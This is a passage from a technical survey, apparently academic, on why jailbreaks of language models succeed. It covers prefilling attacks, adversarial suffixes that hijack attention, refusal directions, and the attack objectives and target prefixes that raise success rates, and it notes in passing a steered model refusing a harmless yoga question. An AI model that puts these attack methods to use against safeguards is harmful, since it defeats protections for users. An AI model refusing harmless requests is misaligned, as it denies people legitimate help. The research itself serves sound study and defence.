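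Starting Llama-2-7B-Chat's response with the first five tokens of a harmful answer, a technique called prefilling, led to harmful output in 42.1% of cases. Using forty tokens raised the rate to 57.0%, so the first five accounted for most of the effect.

The probability of a whole harmful answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each conditional on the tokens before it, so training can bring it close to zero by reducing only the first factor. Qi and colleagues give the extreme case of a model that assigns zero probability to the first harmful token but would continue with certainty if that token appeared. The token probabilities under Suffix A follow the same pattern, with one small factor followed by large ones.

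They suggest two reasons why training stops there. First, people who write example answers don't normally begin a harmful reply and then refuse halfway through. Second, preference training scores the model's own responses, and once these reliably open with a refusal, there are hardly any partly written harmful answers to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on gradients. As derived earlier for a single token, the gradient at the target's logit shrinks as the target's probability approaches 1. The same formula applies when a developer trains a model on refusals. If the base model can already complete a refusal after its first few words, the later words produce small gradients and training mainly changes the opening. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also attributed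 shallow alignment to gradients that concentrate on early tokens.

To check the premise, Lyu and colleagues fed 256 harmful instructions to the base versions of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, each with a refusal and a harmful answer. For both types of answer, the average next-token probability rose sharply after the first positions and then levelled off. The proof assumes that this probability eventually comes arbitrarily close to 1, but the measurements support only a weaker version of that assumption. They argue that values around 0.5 are already high for open-ended text. At 0.5, however, the gradient at the token's logit is still half its maximum size. The argument is therefore a better explanation for later tokens receiving a weaker training signal than for their receiving almost none.

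Fine-tuning experiments provide more direct evidence that the opening of the response matters. When Qi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, the next-token distribution changed most at the first few positions, and six gradient steps raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%. They repeated the fine-tuning with a penalty that strongly discouraged changes to the first five tokens and weakly discouraged changes to later tokens. The final rate of harmful answers was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the penalty.

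The first token doesn't always separate a refusal from a harmful answer. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* (2026) compared how Llama and Gemma-2 models responded to harmful prompts that they refused and to successful jailbreaks of the same prompts. In about 10% of cases, both responses began with the same word. Those responses must have diverged later, so a measurement limited to the first token could miss the change.

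### Extending alignment beyond the opening

If alignment is weak after the first few tokens, one remedy is to train the model to refuse from later positions too. Qi and colleagues did this by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on what they call safety recovery examples, in which a harmful answer breaks off and a refusal follows. They used 256 harmful instructions, and the refusal came immediately half of the time and otherwise after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer. They also included harmless instructions with the model's original responses to preserve its usefulness.

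The divergence from the base model increased at later positions, as intended. Harmful output after a five-token prefill fell from 42.1% to 2.8%, and after a forty-token prefill from 57.0% to 4.5%. GCG also succeeded less often, though the reduction was smaller. The win rate of ordinary answers against a reference model fell slightly, from 51.8% to 49.5%. All the prefills in this test were shorter than the longest harmful openings in the training data, so the results don't show whether the model would recover from a much longer prefill.

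Later work supports the diagnosis but favours a different remedy. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) changed the training procedure and measured how strongly the models then suppressed the tokens of unsafe responses. Between positions 20 and 100, average suppression across three models rose from 3.3 with standard DPO to 9.0 with the new procedure, and the models also resisted prefilling better. This is consistent with the idea that deeper alignment helps, but the comparison with standard DPO doesn't show whether the new procedure is better than recovery examples.

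*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model may already represent the harm in its answer without this affecting the next token. It inserted the tokens that normally mark the start of an assistant's turn partway through responses, and examined the model's hidden states (its internal activations) at those tokens. Harmful and harmless responses became easier to tell apart from these states as the response grew longer. The hidden states at ordinary generated tokens gave a much weaker signal. Low divergence from the base model at later positions is therefore not evidence that the aligned model no longer represents the harm.

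Lyu and colleagues argue that extending safety training deeper into the response is the wrong goal. They inserted a short harmful passage into the middle of a refusal and found that the model could continue from it harmfully, even after many tokens of refusing. Recovery examples don't directly cover this case, because their harmful text starts at the beginning of the response. Lyu and colleagues propose training models to return to a refusal from harmful text at any position. But their test requires control over the partial response, which someone who can change only the prompt doesn't have.

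*ShallowDefend* (2026) also intervenes early, but in a different form. Its models write an assessment of the request, followed by a decision token that determines how the response continues. The divergence between its aligned and unaligned models is spread across the assessment, peaks around the decision token and then fades. In such a model, the distribution near the decision token is the most informative about safety, and the first token of the response may reveal little.

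### How concentration changes as the response grows

Lyu and colleagues found that probabilities rise along fixed texts. Yang and colleagues found a similar trend in text that models generate themselves. They computed the branching factor over every five tokens of output from Llama-3-70B and its aligned version on three tasks. In most cases, the branching factor fell smoothly as the response grew. The aligned model's branching factor started much lower, so it had less room to fall.

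The branching factor fell even when the prompt was a string of random characters, which suggests that the decline doesn't depend on the meaning of the text. To test this, Yang and colleagues replaced the beginning of a model's output with random tokens and let it continue. In both base and aligned models, the branching factor generally jumped at the point of replacement and then fell again as the model added its own text. They conclude that models narrow their predictions as they condition on their own output, and that alignment separately lowers the starting branching factor and makes the early decline steeper.

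Meaningful surprises had a similar effect. In another test, a model received a task, a partial plan and a message about what had happened next. The branching factor was higher when the message described an event that spoiled part of the plan, or contained random noise, than when it reported expected progress. The increase was smaller in heavily aligned models.

These tests did not use adversarial suffixes, but they suggest that a gibberish suffix, which is also unexpected text, might spread out the next-token distribution even as the search pushes probability towards the target. The net effect would then depend on the model and on how far the search had gone. If the model starts to produce the target, its own output should help to narrow the distribution again.

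A small amount of aligned text may be enough to start this narrowing. Yang and colleagues had the Llama-3-70B base model write most of each response, but whenever its most likely token had a low probability, the smaller Llama-3-8B-Instruct supplied one word. Most of these substitutions came early in the response, and the branching factor fell quickly on a set of general instructions and more slowly on multiple-choice questions. Yang and colleagues take this as support for the idea that alignment steers a model towards predictable continuations that the base model already contains.

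The result fits the experiment in which base models continued a refusal phrase safely, although that experiment measured harm rather than the spread of predictions. It is weaker evidence than a test with a fixed opening would be. The smaller model supplied tokens exactly where the base model was least certain, so replacing those steps could itself account for part of the decline. The substitutions could also occur anywhere in the response, even if most were early.

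Because the branching factor is an average, a large change at the opening barely affects it. Suppose a 200-token response has a branching factor of 1.2. If an attack raises the entropy of the first token from 0.10 to 0.74 nats, as in the earlier three-token example, and leaves the other positions unchanged, the branching factor rises only to 1.204.

### Reasoning models

In a reasoning model, the first tokens after the prompt belong to a chain of thought, the working that the model writes before its answer. No published study appears to have measured how an optimised jailbreak changes a reasoning model's first-token probabilities, either at the start of the chain of thought or at the start of the answer. Existing studies either examine ordinary tasks or track refusal without measuring token probabilities.

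On ordinary tasks, next-token probability is highly concentrated in chains of thought. Yang and colleagues found that, on multiple-choice questions, Llama models trained on outputs from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 had a lower branching factor than standard aligned Llama models at every length tested. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* (2025) examined more than a million tokens and found that most had very low entropy, while the few with high entropy tended to connect one step of the reasoning to the next. *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026) reports the same pattern in 45.9 million tokens from models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contributed almost nothing to the total entropy. Uncertainty can therefore return at transitions throughout a chain of thought, despite the general decline.

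The first token of the chain of thought may reveal little about whether a model will refuse, even when the outcome can largely be predicted from the model's hidden state at that token. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, tested Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think, Phi-4-Reasoning and GPT-OSS-20B on harmful and benign prompts. A simple classifier using the hidden state at the first thinking token predicted whether the model would eventually refuse, with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.95. A classifier given only which token the model had written did little better than chance.

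*Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) lists five opening sentences from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B's chains of thought for one harmful request, all beginning with the same two words. When the researchers restarted the model 15 times from each sentence, the average compliance score ranged from 0.00 to 0.98 across the five sentences. A model could therefore be almost certain of the first two words whether it was going to refuse or comply.

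The two studies differ on how much the rest of the chain of thought matters. Ri and colleagues cut chains of thought short after 20% of their length, sampled several answers from each, and scored the variation in outcomes from 0 (complete agreement) to 1 (an even split between refusal and compliance). The average score was below 0.2 for every model, and 95% agreement would give a score of about 0.2. Yamaguchi and colleagues found that fixing the whole chain of thought made outcomes much more consistent than fixing only the prompt, so different chains from the same prompt can lead to different decisions.

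These findings are compatible, because a classifier can predict most outcomes from the start while some prompts remain undecided. Yamaguchi and colleagues examined 32 such prompts for each of two models. In the distilled Llama model, the first sentence often settled the outcome, whereas in GPT-OSS-20B it settled more gradually. The difference may come from GPT-OSS-20B's explicit training in reasoning about safety policies, but the models also differ in size and family, so this comparison can't establish the cause.

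The end of the chain of thought may matter as well. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) used a classifier on hidden states to track refusal in several partially aligned reasoning models. The refusal signal dropped sharply at the last few positions of the reasoning, where the model writes a fixed closing sequence of tokens. If the same drop occurs under an optimised attack, the relevant probabilities would be those at the start of the answer. These depend on the preceding chain of thought, so measuring them would require sampling many chains for each prompt.

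## How a short prompt can shift the next token so far

The target-likelihood objective determines which way an attack pushes the next-token distribution, but it doesn't explain why a few extra input tokens can push it so far. In Thompson and Sklar's example, bringing "Sure" to even odds against all other openings would take a 32.5-nat increase in its log-odds, which multiplies its odds by more than 10¹⁴.

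The output layer accounts for part of this sensitivity. It computes each token's logit as the dot product of a fixed vector for that token, uᵢ, with the model's final internal state h. If a prompt changes h by δ, the gap between the logits of tokens a and b changes by (uₐ − u_b)·δ, and the ratio of their probabilities is multiplied by the exponential of that amount. A moderate change in h can therefore produce a very large change in the odds. For example, if a change in h multiplies the ratio by 10⁷, a change twice as large in the same direction would multiply it by 10¹⁴, ignoring a normalisation step that most models apply before the output layer. How a short prompt produces the change in h is harder to explain.

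### Which tokens a short prompt can reach

In *What's the Magic Word?*, Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023) applied control theory, the study of how inputs steer a system towards a desired state, to prompting. They call a token reachable from a given text if adding some prompt of at most k tokens makes it the model's most likely next token. To estimate how many tokens are reachable, they took passages of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikipedia, chose a next token for each, and searched for a prompt to put in front of the passage. They tried longer prompts only when shorter ones failed, up to ten tokens.

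The table gives the share of cases in which the search succeeded within that limit.

| Chosen next token | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The one that follows in the article | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| One of the model's 75 most likely | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| One drawn at random from the vocabulary | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

For the first two kinds of target, the share of failures fell roughly exponentially with prompt length, so each extra token removed about the same fraction of the remaining failures. The results for the 75 most likely tokens come from only 25 passages (10 for Falcon-40B), so they are less precise than results from the same number of independent cases.

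The random targets are the most relevant to jailbreaks because a jailbreak's affirmative opening also starts out very unlikely. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely after the search added four tokens or fewer. Among the random targets that the search reached, the prompt length needed hardly depended on the token's initial rank. Initial probability also predicted this length poorly, although tokens that were already very likely never needed the longest prompts. A low starting probability therefore gives little protection against a prompt search.

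These rates are lower bounds, because a search can miss a prompt that exists. The task was also easier than a jailbreak in some respects, because the search had to control only one token and the base models were continuing encyclopaedia text, with no trained refusal to overcome. The added prompt came before the fixed text, whereas an adversarial suffix comes after the request. A token counted as reached if it was the most likely by any margin, so the experiment doesn't show how concentrated the distribution became.

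Bhargava and colleagues also proved a theorem, but it sets a limit on what prompts can do. It concerns attention, the operation through which a language model passes information between token positions. At each position, an attention layer forms a weighted average of vectors from other positions, and the weights come from a softmax over scores. Let g be the sum of the exponentiated scores of the fixed text, and let α be the highest score that any prompt token can get. Then k prompt tokens together receive at most this share of the weight:

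k·exp(α) / (g + k·exp(α))

According to the theorem, no prompt of k tokens can correct the layer's output if the fixed text alone puts it more than a certain distance from the desired output. That distance grows in proportion to k.

The formula also suggests how a short prompt might outweigh a longer text. Suppose 30 fixed tokens each have a score of 0, so that g is 30. Ten prompt tokens with the same score get 25% of the weight. If their scores rise to 3, they get 87%, and at 5 they get 98%. But the proof covers only a single attention layer, so it can't establish that any particular token is reachable in a complete model, and the evidence for that comes from the searches.

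### The prompt as evidence

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, offer an explanation based on probability theory. They write the model's distribution over texts as a mixture of an ill-behaved component P₋ and a well-behaved component P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt (and has nothing to do with the attention score above). After a prompt s, Bayes' rule gives that component a new weight w, where

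w / (1 − w) = α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s)

A prompt that is more likely under the ill-behaved component than under the well-behaved one multiplies the odds of the ill-behaved component by the ratio of those two probabilities. In log-odds, the evidence from successive sentences adds up, measured in nats.

Suppose the ill-behaved component starts with a weight of 0.001 and each sentence supplies 1 nat of evidence for it. Suppose also that this component begins its reply with "Sure" with probability 0.6, while the well-behaved one almost never does.

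| Sentences | Log-odds of the ill-behaved component | Its weight | Probability of "Sure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6.9 | 0.001 | 0.0006 |
| 3 | −3.9 | 0.020 | 0.012 |
| 5 | −1.9 | 0.129 | 0.078 |
| 7 | 0.1 | 0.523 | 0.314 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 0.957 | 0.574 |
| 14 | 7.1 | 0.999 | 0.600 |

The two components become equally likely after about seven sentences. Making the initial weight a hundred times smaller would add fewer than five sentences, because the number needed depends on the logarithm of the weight.

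In this example, the probability of "Sure" can't rise above 0.6, because the model's prediction is a weighted average of the two components' predictions and the higher of those is 0.6. Reweighting can explain how a prompt displaces a refusal, but it can give one word a probability of 0.99 only if a component already gives that word at least 0.99. A real prompt would also change each component's predictions, in ways this argument doesn't cover.

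The main theorem turns this reasoning into a guarantee. Wolf and colleagues score each sentence from −1 (very bad behaviour) to +1 (very good), and assume that the ill-behaved component's average score is at most γ, a negative number, after any prompt. They also assume that text drawn from this component keeps supplying more than β nats of evidence per sentence on average. There is then a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, with a length in sentences of

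(ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4) / β

With α = 0.001, β = 1 and ε = 0.1, this comes to about 11 sentences. It is longer than the seven needed for even odds because the model must behave almost entirely like the ill-behaved component. Shorter prompts may also work, since the theorem guarantees only that one of this length exists.

The theorem applies only if its assumptions hold. Splitting the distribution in two is the weakest of them, because any distribution can be written as a mixture in many ways. The strong assumptions are that one component behaves badly whatever the prompt, and that its text always remains distinguishable from the other's. If the two components came to predict the same continuations, further sentences would provide no evidence for one over the other. The theorem would still apply after training that made bad behaviour very rare, unless that training reduced α to exactly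 zero.

Wolf and colleagues tested the predicted dynamics on Llama-2-13B-chat. They couldn't extract a component from the model, so they substituted a copy fine-tuned to display the undesirable side of a trait they call agreeableness. Text sampled from the copy supplied about 20 nats of evidence per sentence. When they prompted the original model with such text, its predictions moved towards the copy's, and its behaviour changed after about three sentences, close to the number they calculated from their fitted values. A default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

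Wolf and colleagues estimate ln(1/α) at between 18 and 30 for the two traits they tested, which would put the initial weight between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹³. This is far smaller than the 0.001 in the worked example, but each sentence also carries far more evidence. Their estimate of β for the base model was only a fifth as large as for the aligned model. They conjecture that alignment might make bad behaviour less probable and also easier to pick out with a prompt.

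The experiment supports the prediction that behaviour changes abruptly after a few sentences. It is weaker evidence that the model consists of two components, because a model that tended to continue in the style of recent text would respond much the same way.

The argument is harder to apply to the unreadable suffixes that GCG produces. The prompts in the theorem and in these experiments are samples of text in the ill-behaved style, whereas gibberish is improbable under either component. Bayes' rule doesn't require a probable prompt. If a suffix has a probability of e⁻¹⁵⁰ under the ill-behaved component and e⁻¹⁶⁰ under the well-behaved one, it adds 10 nats to the log-odds of the ill-behaved component, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. But the theorem doesn't imply that gibberish is more probable under the ill-behaved component, and the experiments with readable text can't settle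 whether it is. The account would also predict nothing if the split could be chosen after seeing a successful suffix, because one could choose a split that makes the suffix typical of the ill-behaved part. A fair test would fix the two components first and then measure the ratio of the two probabilities for suffixes that succeeded and suffixes that failed.

Bhargava and colleagues' results are another reason to be cautious about explaining jailbreaks as a contest between personas. Their prompts made arbitrary words more likely to follow encyclopaedia passages, which seems to have nothing to do with good or bad behaviour. Short prompts can evidently change a token's probability a great deal without such a contest, so a successful suffix need not involve one either.

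### Attention just before the response

Chat software wraps each user message in a template of marker tokens. The last few markers follow the message and open the assistant's turn. The model predicts the first token of its response from its internal state at the final marker. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), removing the markers after the message lowered the refusal rate on harmful instructions from 100% to 85.3% for Llama-2-chat-7B, from 96.0% to 58.9% for Llama-3-Instruct-8B and from 98.0% to 81.3% for Qwen2-Instruct-7B. These markers therefore affect refusal even without an attack.

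An adversarial suffix normally sits directly before the markers. Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) examined what happens at that position in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*. They generated 1,200 GCG suffixes for Gemma-2-2B, each optimised for a single request, and combined them with 741 harmful instructions. Most suffixes worked on more than 2% of the instructions, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. They call the share of instructions a suffix works on its universality.

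To find out which connections the attacks relied on, researchers took 1,000 successful jailbreaks and blocked the flow of information from the suffix to one group of later positions at a time. Blocking the flow to the markers made the attacks fail consistently, while blocking other routes did so only occasionally. This is partly due to the architecture, since only the markers lie between the suffix and the response. Without that route, the suffix can't influence the first response token.

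The tests with a fixed opening are more informative, because later response tokens can still draw on the suffix directly. When Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the response to begin with an affirmative token, blocking the route to the markers still defeated nearly all of the attacks. When they supplied a full affirmative opening, blocking that route still defeated more than 60% of the attacks for most suffixes. The suffixes must therefore do more than make an agreeable first word likely, even though the target-likelihood objective rewards only that.

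They also ran the reverse experiment on 300 pairs of attacks, where each pair had one failed and one successful attack on the same instruction. They copied the attention outputs at the marker positions from the successful run into the failed one, which turned most of the failures into successes. Copying the outputs for the first few response tokens as well converted slightly more. For GCG on this model, changing the attention outputs at the markers is usually enough to make an attack succeed.

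Ben-Tov and colleagues next measured how much the suffix contributes to the attention output at the final marker. If y is the whole output and yₛ the part that comes from the suffix, the suffix's dominance is

(yₛ · y) / (y · y)

The dominance scores of all contributing tokens add up to 1. Averaged over the upper half of the layers, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of the other additions tested, which included random strings, ordinary text, formatting instructions and a hand-written jailbreak. In some layers the suffix supplied nearly all of the output, and the harmful instruction contributed almost nothing. This is possible under the earlier attention formula because a few tokens with high attention scores can receive most of the weight, even when the rest of the text is longer.

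The link between dominance and universality is a correlation. Across 350 suffixes, the rank correlation was 0.55 in the layer where it was strongest (95% confidence interval 0.47 to 0.62). It persisted when Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated dominance only from attacks that ended in refusal, so it isn't just a by-product of success. Qwen2.5-1.5B gave similar results. The correlation leaves much of the variation in universality unexplained. Dominance measures only the size of a suffix's contribution, so two suffixes with equal dominance could push the model's state in different directions.

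Another experiment supports the view that the strongest connections play a causal role. Ben-Tov and colleagues ranked the contributions from the user's input to the markers by attention weight and reduced the top 1% to a tenth of their size. The success rate of a set of GCG prompts fell from about 60% to 9.3% on Gemma-2-2B, 16.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B and 23.7% on Llama-3.1-8B. Scores on two tests of general ability fell by at most about 2 percentage points. The procedure doesn't identify the suffix in advance, so it may also weaken connections from the rest of the message. All of these experiments used GCG, and most used one model with 2 billion parameters. The lower dominance of the hand-written prompt suggests that readable jailbreaks may work differently.

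### The refusal direction

Attention determines how much information from the suffix reaches the markers, but the effect on the response depends on what that information is. A model's internal state at each position is a vector with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for a direction in this space that controls refusal. At each layer and marker position, they averaged the internal states separately for 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions, and took the difference between the two averages as a candidate direction. They then kept the candidate that controlled refusal best on a separate set of instructions.

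They then intervened on this direction in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. Removing it from the internal states made the models much less likely to refuse 100 harmful instructions, while adding it made them refuse harmless ones. Gemma-7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Both interventions worked across five model families, which is strong evidence that the direction affects refusal.

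There is less evidence that suffixes work by suppressing the refusal direction. Arditi and colleagues studied one adversarial suffix on Qwen-1.8B-Chat, using 128 harmful instructions that the model normally refused. At the last position before the response, the refusal direction was strong for the instructions alone and for the instructions followed by a random suffix of the same length. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level of harmless instructions. In the eight attention heads (parallel units within attention layers) that contributed most to the direction, attention moved from the instruction to the suffix. This fits the later findings on Gemma-2-2B and suggests that the suffix displaces the instruction, so less information about the harmful request reaches the markers and the refusal direction then weakens. But Arditi and colleagues only observed these changes. Testing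 the last step would require restoring the direction with the suffix still in place and checking whether the refusal returned.

One direction can be enough to control refusal, but later work found that it isn't the only one that can. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) found cones of directions that control refusal, with up to five dimensions, in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model it tested. Any combination of a cone's basis directions with non-negative weights should strengthen refusal, and removing directions sampled from inside the cones made attacks succeed.

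*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed a separate direction for each of 11 sets of refusals. The directions for refusals based on safety or content policy were more similar to one another than to those for refusals due to a missing capability or an unclear request. Yet steering along any of the directions produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper attributes this to a core of internal features that the directions share, with additional features that shape the style of each refusal.

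It is also unclear what the direction represents. Arditi and colleagues say it might represent harm or danger, or nothing that can be described simply. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* provides evidence that the two concepts are distinct. Internal states grouped by whether the request was harmful at the end of the instruction, but by whether the model refused at the end of the markers. Steering along the harmfulness and refusal directions also had opposite effects in a task designed to tell them apart. A suffix could therefore suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, which might explain why Zou and colleagues had earlier found that adversarial suffixes barely altered a model's representation of harmfulness.

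### Whether one account covers all jailbreaks

The refusal direction describes an average over many prompts, so it may miss what made a particular jailbreak work. *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models* looked for the smallest internal change that would undo each jailbreak. The method pairs each successful jailbreak with the plain request that the model refused. It then replaces parts of the model's internal state on the jailbreak with the matching parts from the plain request, one token position and one interpretable direction at a time, until the model's first response token matches that of the refusal.

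On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, six to eight such changes in the early layers were enough on average. Gemma-3-27B needed about nine, and only from the middle layers onwards. Two earlier methods usually failed even after 20 changes. Their failures may reflect how they selected changes, rather than the lack of a general mechanism. They averaged their estimates over all token positions, and the new method also did worse on Gemma-2-2B when it averaged in the same way or chose all the changes at once.

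The location of the changes connects this study to the work on attention. In Llama's early layers, most of the selected changes were at tokens in the user's message. By the middle layers, they had shifted towards the markers, although some remained in the message, mainly at punctuation. The same shift appeared in Gemma-2-2B. The jailbreaks came from a collection covering 35 methods, so the markers seem to matter for more than GCG suffixes, even if information reaches them by different routes.

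In one AutoDAN jailbreak of Llama, two changes in a middle layer restored the refusal. One, at a marker position, strengthened a feature associated with harmful requests. The other, at a punctuation token in the message, weakened a feature associated with harmless programming questions. The jailbreak had apparently both hidden the harm and made the request look harmless, and a single refusal direction would not separate these two effects. In an early layer, however, restoring the refusal took five changes, and the last strengthened a feature associated with harmless questions, which the study couldn't explain.

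The study assumes, based on earlier work, that different jailbreaks rely on different mechanisms. It doesn't measure how much the necessary changes vary between attack methods, so it shows that individual explanations are possible but doesn't rule out a common one. Its main test also covers only the first response token. Restoring the opening word of a refusal is good evidence about what controls that word, but the model may still go on to answer.

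## Whether concentration makes an attack succeed

A prompt can make an affirmative opening very likely and still not get a harmful answer. Let a be the probability that a response begins with the target prefix, h₁ the chance that a response with this opening turns out to be harmful, and h₀ the same chance for responses that open in any other way. The overall chance of a harmful answer is then

P(harmful) = a·h₁ + (1 − a)·h₀

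Concentration on the target is sufficient for success only if h₁ is close to 1, and necessary only if h₀ is close to 0. The prompt can affect all three quantities. A suffix might weaken refusal beyond the opening, as the attention experiments on Gemma-2-2B suggest, or it might make the model's response unrelated to the request. The target-likelihood objective scores only the prefix, so it doesn't measure either effect.

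### Affirmative openings without harmful answers

Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) report in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* that GCG found a suffix that gave Gemma 1.1 7B a more than 60% chance of starting its response with the target, but the model then completed the response harmlessly. They say models frequently do this. They call the affirmative objective, which scores a suffix by how likely it makes the target, inconsistent. By this they mean that a better score doesn't guarantee a stronger attack, so even a search that always found the highest-scoring suffix could fail.

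Zhu, Amos and colleagues (2024), in *AdvPrefix*, measured how often this happens. They ran 800 GCG attacks with the standard target on Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, and labelled every response by hand. About 90% of the attacks failed on each model, but they failed in different ways. Llama-2 mostly refused. Gemma-2 rarely refused, but gave incomplete or unfaithful answers. Incomplete answers might stop after restating the request. Unfaithful ones were off-topic, vague or unrealistic, such as a reply that treated a request about planting a bomb as a gardening question.

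Attacks with lower final loss met fewer refusals but produced more incomplete and unfaithful answers, and the failure rate stayed above 80%. In terms of the formula, a rose while h₁ remained low. Prefilling the response with the target, which sets a to 1, eliminated refusals, but the success rate was not much higher than that of the ordinary attack. No search could concentrate more probability on the prefix, so the test is strong evidence that, for this target, concentration alone is not enough for an attack to succeed.

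The prefilling test by Qi and colleagues isn't directly comparable, because they took their prefill from an actual harmful answer and used a different judge. But many responses with a forced opening were harmless in their test too.

A lenient judge can overstate how often an attack succeeds. Zhu and colleagues compared three existing judges with their own hand labels and found that a judge could report a success rate of nearly 40% on Gemma-2 when the true rate was 10%. The judges never labelled a direct refusal as a success. Their errors came from incomplete and unfaithful answers, which a high-probability affirmative opening tends to produce when the attack fails.

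A suffix can also make the model produce the target first token by leading it to answer a different request. *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks* (Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion, 2024) used an attack that maximises the probability of a single affirmative first token. On Gemma-7B, very long suffixes often produced this token, but the model then answered an unrelated request. The longest suffixes tested had the lowest success rate but not the lowest average log-probability for the target token. Otherwise, success rate and log-probability followed a similar trend as suffix length changed, so first-token probability was informative about success but did not determine it.

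The full attack by Andriushchenko and colleagues reached a 100% success rate on many models, including Llama-2-Chat at up to 70 billion parameters and GPT-4o, with GPT-4 as the judge. The attack also places each request in a hand-written template, so this result does not show that control of one token is enough. Ben-Tov and Sharif tested the template on Gemma-3-12B without an optimised suffix. The average harmfulness score over 100 requests was 72%, compared with 2% with neither the template nor an optimised suffix. Optimising a suffix inside the template for a single request added at most about 6 points on average. The template therefore accounted for most of the harmfulness score on this model, although Andriushchenko and colleagues also relied on the suffix search for the Llama models.

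There is also evidence that lower loss helps. Ben-Tov and Sharif ranked their 14 search methods by the harmfulness of the answers, and the order was close to the ranking by loss (rank correlation of magnitude 0.90). The two findings are compatible. Weak search methods leave the loss high and mostly get refusals, so a better method removes an obstacle that every attack faces. A rank correlation also doesn't show how often the best method succeeds. Ben-Tov and Sharif also used different targets, with varied affirmative openings instead of one fixed formula.

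### The effect of choosing a different target

If h₁ is the bottleneck, an attack should succeed more often when its target is an opening that the model tends to follow with a full answer. Zhu and colleagues tested this by replacing the standard target with prefixes chosen for each model and request. They favoured those that usually led to harmful completions and that the model was already relatively likely to produce. With the longer of the two suffix lengths tested, GCG's success rate on Llama-3 rose from 16% to 70%.

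The table gives their results for all four models at that length. The last column is the number of successes divided by the number of responses that were not direct refusals, a rough estimate of how often the model followed through once it had begun to comply.

| Model | Target | Direct refusals | Success | Success among non-refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | Standard | 49.7% | 26.1% | 52% |
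| | Selected | 52.1% | 37.5% | 78% |
| Llama-3-8B | Standard | 37.3% | 16.4% | 26% |
| | Selected | 14.0% | 70.0% | 81% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Standard | 48.8% | 16.5% | 32% |
| | Selected | 11.0% | 61.0% | 69% |
| Gemma-2-9B | Standard | 5.3% | 9.5% | 10% |
| | Selected | 5.3% | 53.3% | 56% |

The comparison is clearest on Gemma-2, which refused equally often with either target, so the whole gain came from what it wrote when it didn't refuse. Llama-3 and Llama-3.1 also refused less often, probably because the new openings were easier to elicit. When Zhu and colleagues changed only the start of the standard target from "Sure, here" to "Here", to which Llama-3 assigns a much higher probability, the final loss fell and the success rate rose.

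The judge that scored these attacks also helped select the prefixes, which could have inflated the gains. But the relative improvements also appeared with the three other judges, so this overlap is unlikely to explain most of the effect.

The "selected" rows come from a version of the loss that accepts any of four prefixes. It minimises the negative logarithm of their combined probability, so the loss is the same however that probability is divided among them. A version with a single selected prefix had success rates of 38.6% on Llama-2, 69.7% on Llama-3, 53.5% on Llama-3.1 and 51.0% on Gemma-2. Allowing the probability to be split among four prefixes lowered the success rate by at most about one percentage point and sometimes raised it. Because the four-prefix loss still allows probability to concentrate on one prefix, this result is only indirect evidence about whether concentration is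 necessary.

Geisler and colleagues optimised the expected harmfulness of the model's responses instead of the probability of a fixed target. They estimated it from a few responses scored by a judge. The affirmative objective is the special case in which the only response considered is the target and its score is always 1. The new objective roughly doubled GCG's success rate on Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B. On a version of Llama 3 with circuit breakers, a defence that trains the model to disrupt the internal states behind harmful output, success rose from 2% to 50%. A search guided by a judge may exploit that judge's mistakes, but the results agree with those from selected prefixes, where attacks also improved when the objective took account of the text after the opening.

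### What changes during an attack

Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) measured how harmful models' responses were throughout each attack in *Tail-Aware Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of the paper that proposed the entropy loss. They ran GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and BEAST, which builds a suffix from tokens to which the target model assigns high probability. The targets were Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, and the version of Llama 2 7B that Qi and colleagues had trained to recover from harmful openings. For each of 100 requests from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests, they sampled up to 50 responses to every intermediate prompt, or 500 in some experiments. A judge model scored each response from 0 to 1, and a score above 0.5 counted as a success.

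The first number in each cell is the ASR with one sample, and the second is the ASR with 50.

| Model | AutoDAN | BEAST | PAIR | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
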